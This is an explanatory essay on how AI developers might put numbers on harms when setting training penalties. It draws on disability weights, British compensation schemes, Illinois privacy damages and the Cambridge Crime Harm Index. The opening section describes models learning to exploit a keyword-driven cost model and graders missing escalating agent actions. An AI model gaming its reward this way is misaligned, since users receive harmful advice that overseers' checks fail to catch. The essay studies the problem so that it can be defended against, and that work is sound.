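A model in training will learn to give answers that score well for the wrong reasons, including harmful answers that the penalty misses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) found that an earlier cost model reacted to keywords more than to meaning. A chatbot trained against such a model could learn to avoid the word "amputation" while still giving advice that leads to one. Severity ratios make such scoring errors more serious, because scoring a critical injury as a minor one would cut the penalty by a factor of 198.

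The same could happen with AI agents, which take actions as well as writing text. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), three language models graded the severity of agents' actions. Their grades mostly agreed with a rule-based score, but all three missed cases where a series of harmful actions got steadily worse. Jiang and colleagues say they did not specifically study how a model might exploit their reward.

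Developers can limit the damage by capping the penalty, or by checking the trained model with a scorer that wasn't used in training. Coarse levels also help, since small errors within a level don't change the penalty, although a model could still learn to stay just below a boundary. Developers can still use injury values with these measures, but the usefulness of a penalty of 198 depends on how accurately the software decides when to apply it.

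### Acts that no sum can justify

Suppose a user says he wants to poison his neighbour and asks which garden plants are deadly. The information is easy to find, so an answer might raise the chance of a death by only 1 in 10,000. At DOT's values, a death counts for about 333 times as much as a minor injury, so the expected penalty is about 0.03 of the penalty for a minor injury. Recommending the window in the gutter example has a larger penalty. If the developer counts the answer as helpful because it does what the user asked, helping him scores better than refusing.

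One response is to make bad scores count for more. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed an idea from economics, that a gain matters less to somebody who already has plenty. If r is the harmlessness score, they replaced it with

2 × r when r is zero or below

ln(r + 1) when r is above zero.

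Suppose one answer scores 6 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. Both add up to 2. The transformation changes the harmlessness scores to −8 and 0.69, so the totals become −2 and 1.69, and training favors the second answer. In a test on a small language model, an automated judge rated the new version's answers more harmless in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and more helpful in 52%.

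The researchers chose the doubling by trying a few values and keeping the one that won most often, so it isn't an estimate of how bad harm is. It applies equally to every score below zero, so a developer could use it with injury values without changing their ratios. But it wouldn't stop the would-be poisoner, because doubling a penalty of 0.03 gives only 0.06.

A developer can prohibit some responses outright and use graded penalties for the rest. For example, under OpenAI's policy for GPT-5, the model must refuse a user who states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner similarly sets a maximum acceptable risk, but a car sometimes has no safe path left and must choose the least bad one. A chatbot can almost always decline, so it can follow a prohibition more strictly.

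Training alone can't guarantee that an AI system will obey a prohibition. A reward of zero makes an act unattractive but not impossible, so the developer may also want a separate filter, such as the one Ji and colleagues trained. Each prohibition also needs a boundary. For example, a parent who asks which garden plants could kill a toddler needs much the same list as a poisoner, so a rule against naming deadly plants would leave the toddler in more danger.

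## Which AI harms have no injury valuation?

Injury values can help set a penalty for a lost hand or a fatal poisoning, but most harms in AI taxonomies are not injuries. Only a few of the 66 or more types listed by Khan and Prithula concern bodily injury or illness. Others include identity theft, wrongful legal action, algorithmic discrimination and "Collapse of Epistemic Trust". *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 1,500 incidents and issues to list 69 types of harm in nine categories, and warns that harms can be hard to quantify.

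Financial losses already come in money. Most of the other harms to people and societies fall into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Existing values |
|---|---|---|
| Injury and illness | Lost hand, depression | Disability weights, compensation schedules, fractions of the VSL |
| Wrongs that other institutions price | Sexual abuse, discrimination, misuse of fingerprints | Victims' compensation, tribunal awards, fixed damages, prison sentences |
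| Harms with no accepted price | Damage to elections, lost trust in shared knowledge | None |

One event can belong to all three categories. For example, a fake sexual image of a politician may make her ill, violate her privacy and discourage other women from standing for office.

### Mental illness and ordinary distress

Disability weights treat mental illness in the same way as injury. The GBD study's 2013 weight for mild depression is 0.145. Charalampous, Maas and Haagsma (2024), in *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states*, give newer European weights for three levels of severity:

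| Condition | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.066 | 0.248 | 0.499 |
| Anxiety disorder | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.390 |

If a companion chatbot's replies cause six months of moderate depression, the loss is 0.248 × 0.5 = 0.12 DALYs. A year of severe depression is a loss of 0.50 DALYs, slightly more than forty years without a thumb (0.44 with the 2013 weight). All of these figures are approximate, since the new weight for mild depression is less than half the GBD's.

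*Burden of anxiety disorders in Colombia* cites a GBD 2023 estimate that mental disorders account for 17.3% of years lived with disability worldwide.

These totals leave out distress that falls short of a diagnosis. According to *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year*, experts wrote the GBD's descriptions of depression to match the main features in diagnostic manuals. For anxiety, *Grading disorder severity and averted burden by access to treatment* reports that researchers estimated severity only from survey respondents who had met the criteria for a disorder in the past 30 days. If a chatbot humiliates a user who then feels wretched and sleeps badly for a week but has no disorder, the harm adds no case, and therefore no loss, to the totals.

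A threshold gives researchers in different countries the same thing to count and keeps everyday sadness from dominating the totals. But researchers can also use surveys to assign weights to milder worry. Charalampous and colleagues report a weight of 0.042 for anxiety about a diagnosis in someone with an otherwise uncomplicated disease, which is higher than their weight for a mild anxiety disorder.

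### Prices for abuse, discrimination and privacy

The British tariff for victims of violent crime also requires a diagnosis. The Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority's *Eligibility for injury payments* lists awards for mental injuries that a psychiatrist or clinical psychologist has confirmed and that substantially impair daily life for at least six weeks. It excludes "temporary mental anxiety".

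When an employer discriminates unlawfully, employment tribunals in Britain can award money for distress even without a diagnosis. The award is for injury to feelings, which *Vento bands update for 2026/2027* (Moore Barlow, 2026) describes as hurt, distress and humiliation, as distinct from psychiatric injury. Tribunals use three ranges called the Vento bands, after a 2002 case. *Eighth Addendum to Presidential Guidance* (Walker and Clarke, 2026) sets the current bands, which apply to claims from 6 April 2026. The next table compares them with some of the tariff's awards.

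| Harm | Scheme | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling mental injury, 6 to 28 weeks | Criminal injuries tariff | £1,000 |
| Disabling mental injury, 2 to 5 years | Criminal injuries tariff | £6,200 |
| Permanent, seriously disabling mental injury | Criminal injuries tariff | £27,000 |
| Physical abuse of an adult | Criminal injuries tariff | £2,000 to £8,200 |
| Rape by one attacker | Criminal injuries tariff | £11,000 |
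| Repeated rapes over up to three years | Criminal injuries tariff | £16,500 |
| Injury to feelings, less serious cases | Vento lower band | £1,300 to £12,600 |
| Injury to feelings, middle band | Vento middle band | £12,600 to £37,700 |
| Injury to feelings, most serious cases | Vento upper band | £37,700 to £62,900 |

Irwin Mitchell's *Discrimination* (2026) gives a lengthy campaign of harassment as an example for the upper Vento band, which starts at £37,700 for distress. The criminal injuries tariff pays £27,000 for a permanent, seriously disabling mental illness. Few people would consider the harassment the worse harm. Employers pay the discrimination awards, while taxpayers fund the tariff. The top of the Vento range has risen from £25,000 in 2002 to £62,900, but the tariff has been frozen since 2012. A developer who took discrimination values from one scheme and mental illness values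 from the other would copy the effects of these budget decisions into the severity scale.

The Vento bands are still useful for comparing discrimination cases. According to Taylor Wessing (2019), tribunals must look at how the treatment affected the particular claimant and must not use the award to punish the employer. That makes the bands a better guide to severity than punitive damages, although the lower band alone covers almost a tenfold range.

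The tariff for abuse covers only crimes of violence, which the *Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme 2012* defines as physical attacks and other violent acts that injure somebody, threats that cause fear of immediate violence, sexual assaults, and arson. If a woman became severely depressed after a stranger circulated AI-generated sexual images of her, the scheme would normally pay her nothing, but it could pay up to £27,000 for the same illness after an assault. The disability weight for her depression would be the same in both cases.

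A public inquiry into child sexual abuse recommended extending the Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme to online abuse. The government refused in April 2025, even though 41 of the 49 responses to its consultation opposed leaving the scope unchanged. Some respondents argued that the psychological effects of non-violent crimes can be as damaging as physical injuries. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme Review* (2025) replied that the change would alter the scheme's purpose, bring in many complex claims and make every victim wait longer. It also objected to a special rule for one group of victims. None of these reasons implies that online abuse does little harm, so a developer shouldn't treat the missing award as a severity of zero.

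Some privacy laws fix damages in advance. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue a company that collects their fingerprints or face scans without written consent. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people suing under the act don't have to show any injury beyond the violation itself.

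With fixed damages, courts don't have to value a loss of privacy, which is often hard to prove. But the amounts are a poor measure of how severe one breach is compared with another. The fivefold difference in damages depends on the company's state of mind, so the person whose face it scanned may be no worse off when the award is higher.

The number of violations matters even more. In 2023 the same court ruled that the restaurant chain White Castle could owe damages for every scan of a worker's fingerprint. The company estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion for as many as 9,500 workers. One $1,000 award per worker would total $9.5 million. Illinois changed the law in 2024 to allow only one award per person, which greatly reduced the potential damages even though what had happened to the workers was the same.

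### Weighting crimes by their sentences

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index puts very different wrongs on one scale by borrowing from criminal courts. Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, objected to crime totals that count every offence equally. They gave each offence a weight based on the starting point in the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, expressed as days in prison:

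total harm = (number of crimes × days) added up over all types of crime.

Suppose a town records 300 thefts with a starting point of 2 days each and one serious assault with a starting point of 1,000 days. The total is 1,600 days. The assault is one crime in 301 but accounts for more than 60% of the harm.

The University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)* explains that the designers wanted a measure that was democratic, reliable and cheap to use. They chose sentencing starting points over actual sentences because actual sentences depend heavily on offenders' previous convictions. The first version scored around 700 offences. London's Metropolitan Police uses the index to decide which men suspected of violence against women and girls to concentrate on. According to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?*, this had led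 to charges against 126 people by March 2025. That figure doesn't show how many the police would have charged without the index.

Critics object that criminal sentences reflect blame as well as harm. Somebody who shoots at a neighbour and misses can go to prison for much longer than a driver who kills a pedestrian through a moment's carelessness. This is a serious problem for AI incidents, because developers rarely intend the harm their systems do. The chatbot user's lost hand might get no weight, since bad advice about a wound is not usually a crime.

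The choice of sentence is also open to dispute. The Office for National Statistics bases its Crime Severity Score on the sentences that courts actually pass. Because Sweden has no sentencing guidelines, *Designing the Swedish Crime Harm Index* compares five possible scales, including the legal minimum, the legal maximum and the views of a panel of judges.

The index is most promising for crimes that people commit with AI, such as fraud, threats and sexual images made without consent. It measures these in a common unit, which disability weights can't do. But the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the crime harm index?* notes that offences under the Online Safety Act have no sentencing guidelines yet, so the index borrows weights from "near" offences. Someone therefore has to judge which older crime an AI-generated image most resembles.

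### How to measure a new weight

Researchers can create a disability weight for a harm that lacks one. The World Health Organization's European office wanted to update its weights for the effects of traffic and other environmental noise, because those for annoyance and disturbed sleep came from a mixture of methods. In autumn 2022, Charalampous and colleagues surveyed 4,056 adults online in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

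The researchers wrote short descriptions of nine new health states in everyday language and mixed them with 73 from earlier studies, from mild anaemia to severe stroke. Each respondent judged 13 random pairs, as in the GBD surveys. The researchers then used the GBD 2010 weights for the 73 earlier states to convert the answers into weights for all 82.

| Health state | New weight | Earlier WHO expert weight |
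|---|---|---|
| Moderate annoyance | 0.006 | – |
| Severe annoyance | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| Disturbed sleep, cause not given | 0.009 | 0.07 (highly disturbed sleep) |
| Disturbed sleep, noise given as the cause | 0.010 | 0.07 (highly disturbed sleep) |

Naming noise as the cause made almost no difference to the weight for disturbed sleep. Each country's results correlated at 0.95 or higher with the pooled results from all four. When respondents saw a pair again, they gave the same answer 78% of the time if the order was the same and 73% if it was reversed.

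The gap between the public's and the experts' weights matters because noise affects so many people. If a million people slept badly for a year, the loss would be 70,000 DALYs with the experts' weight and about 10,000 with the public's. Part of the difference may come from the descriptions, since the experts were judging highly disturbed sleep. Charalampous and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no precise definition of either noise annoyance or sleep disturbance, and that few have interviewed sufferers about them.

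The method also can't establish that annoyance is a loss of health. Respondents have to say which person in each pair is healthier, and the conversion gives every state a weight above zero, so anything researchers include in the survey will come out as at least slightly disabling.

A similar survey could cover distress caused by chatbots. Researchers would first need to interview affected users so that the descriptions matched their experiences, such as shame, lost sleep or withdrawal from friends. They would then mix these states with familiar ones and recruit a few thousand respondents in several countries. They should also test descriptions with and without any mention of the chatbot, because some respondents may blame a person for confiding in a machine.

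The survey would supply only the weight. To calculate DALYs, a developer would also need to know how many users were distressed and for how long. Noise researchers can estimate the number of people disturbed from measured noise levels, but nobody has a comparable formula for conversations with a chatbot. The weight and the user count must also use the same definition of distress. If the weight describes mild distress and the user survey counts only severe distress, the total will be wrong.

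Even a tiny weight can change which harm looks worse. Suppose a chatbot upsets 10,000 users for a week, and the distress is about as bad as noise annoyance. With the weight for moderate annoyance, the loss is

10,000 × 0.006 × (7 / 365) = 1.2 DALYs.

Using the weight for severe annoyance, the 10,000 users' distress totals 2.1, which is worse than a lost hand with treatment, at 1.6. Using the lower weight, the lost hand is worse. Without any weight for distress, the harm to these users is scored as zero.

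This approach wouldn't work for most of the harms in the second group. A person whose face a company has scanned without permission is as healthy as before, so asking "who is healthier?" wouldn't capture the harm. Researchers could ask who is worse off instead, but they would then be measuring welfare loss, and people in different countries may agree less about that.

### Harms with no accepted price

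A survey probably couldn't settle how much is lost when people stop trusting an election. The loss doesn't fall on particular victims whose losses can be added up, and people who disagree about politics may disagree about whether any harm took place. Analysts can value some of the consequences, such as the deaths that result when a false rumour leads people to refuse a vaccine, or the cost of a new election if a court orders one. But that cost is a poor measure of what the voters lost.

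Valuing only some harms could draw attention away from the rest. A developer who ranks faults by DALYs will put a fault that causes one person to lose a thumb above one that gives a million people the wrong date for an election, because the second scores zero. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in 1991. If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks and pays more for those, the worker has a reason to neglect the others. A safety team that has to lower its DALY total each quarter would have the same reason to neglect harms that DALYs don't count.

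Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens with harm scales, but research on environmental noise shows how much a missing weight can matter. In several studies, annoyance and disturbed sleep accounted for most of the DALYs attributed to noise, and the totals would have left out all of those DALYs if the two conditions had no weights. Teams that use no numbers also neglect some harms, probably the ones that get little press coverage, so refusing to use injury values wouldn't make them pay more attention to harms to elections.

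One remedy is to invent a value for every harm that lacks one, but the invented values would look as reliable as the measured ones and could easily dominate the total. The Delphi team's uncertainty about how many deaths "authoritarian lock-in" is equivalent to spanned a factor of a hundred. Uncertainty that large in one entry would make careful work on the weights for hands and thumbs irrelevant to the total.

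It seems better to keep these harms on a separate ordinal scale. Reviewers could agree that a false polling date corrected within minutes is less serious than one that keeps a town's voters at home, and that both are less serious than a campaign that changes a national result. The levels would need concrete descriptions like these, because the two reviewers in the MIT tracker's pilot agreed poorly on severity. Reviewers should also rate patterns over several months, not just single events, to catch the gradual harms that the tracker misses.

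Even with a separate scale, a developer with time for one repair may have to choose between fixing the election fault and fixing one that causes users to lose their hands. If they fix the election fault first and leave another that would cause 20 DALYs, they have in effect judged the damage to the election to be worse than 20 DALYs. They could record such decisions with their reasons, so that outsiders could see the implied values and challenge them. They could also require a senior review of any fault at the top of the ordinal scale, whatever its DALY total.

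In training, the developer could set a separate limit for each kind of harm, as Safe RLHF does for harm in general. The model would then have to keep false claims about voting below one limit and expected injuries below another, so it could not make up for misleading voters by preventing injuries, however many. The developer would still have to choose how strict to make each limit, and injury values can help set only the limit on injuries.
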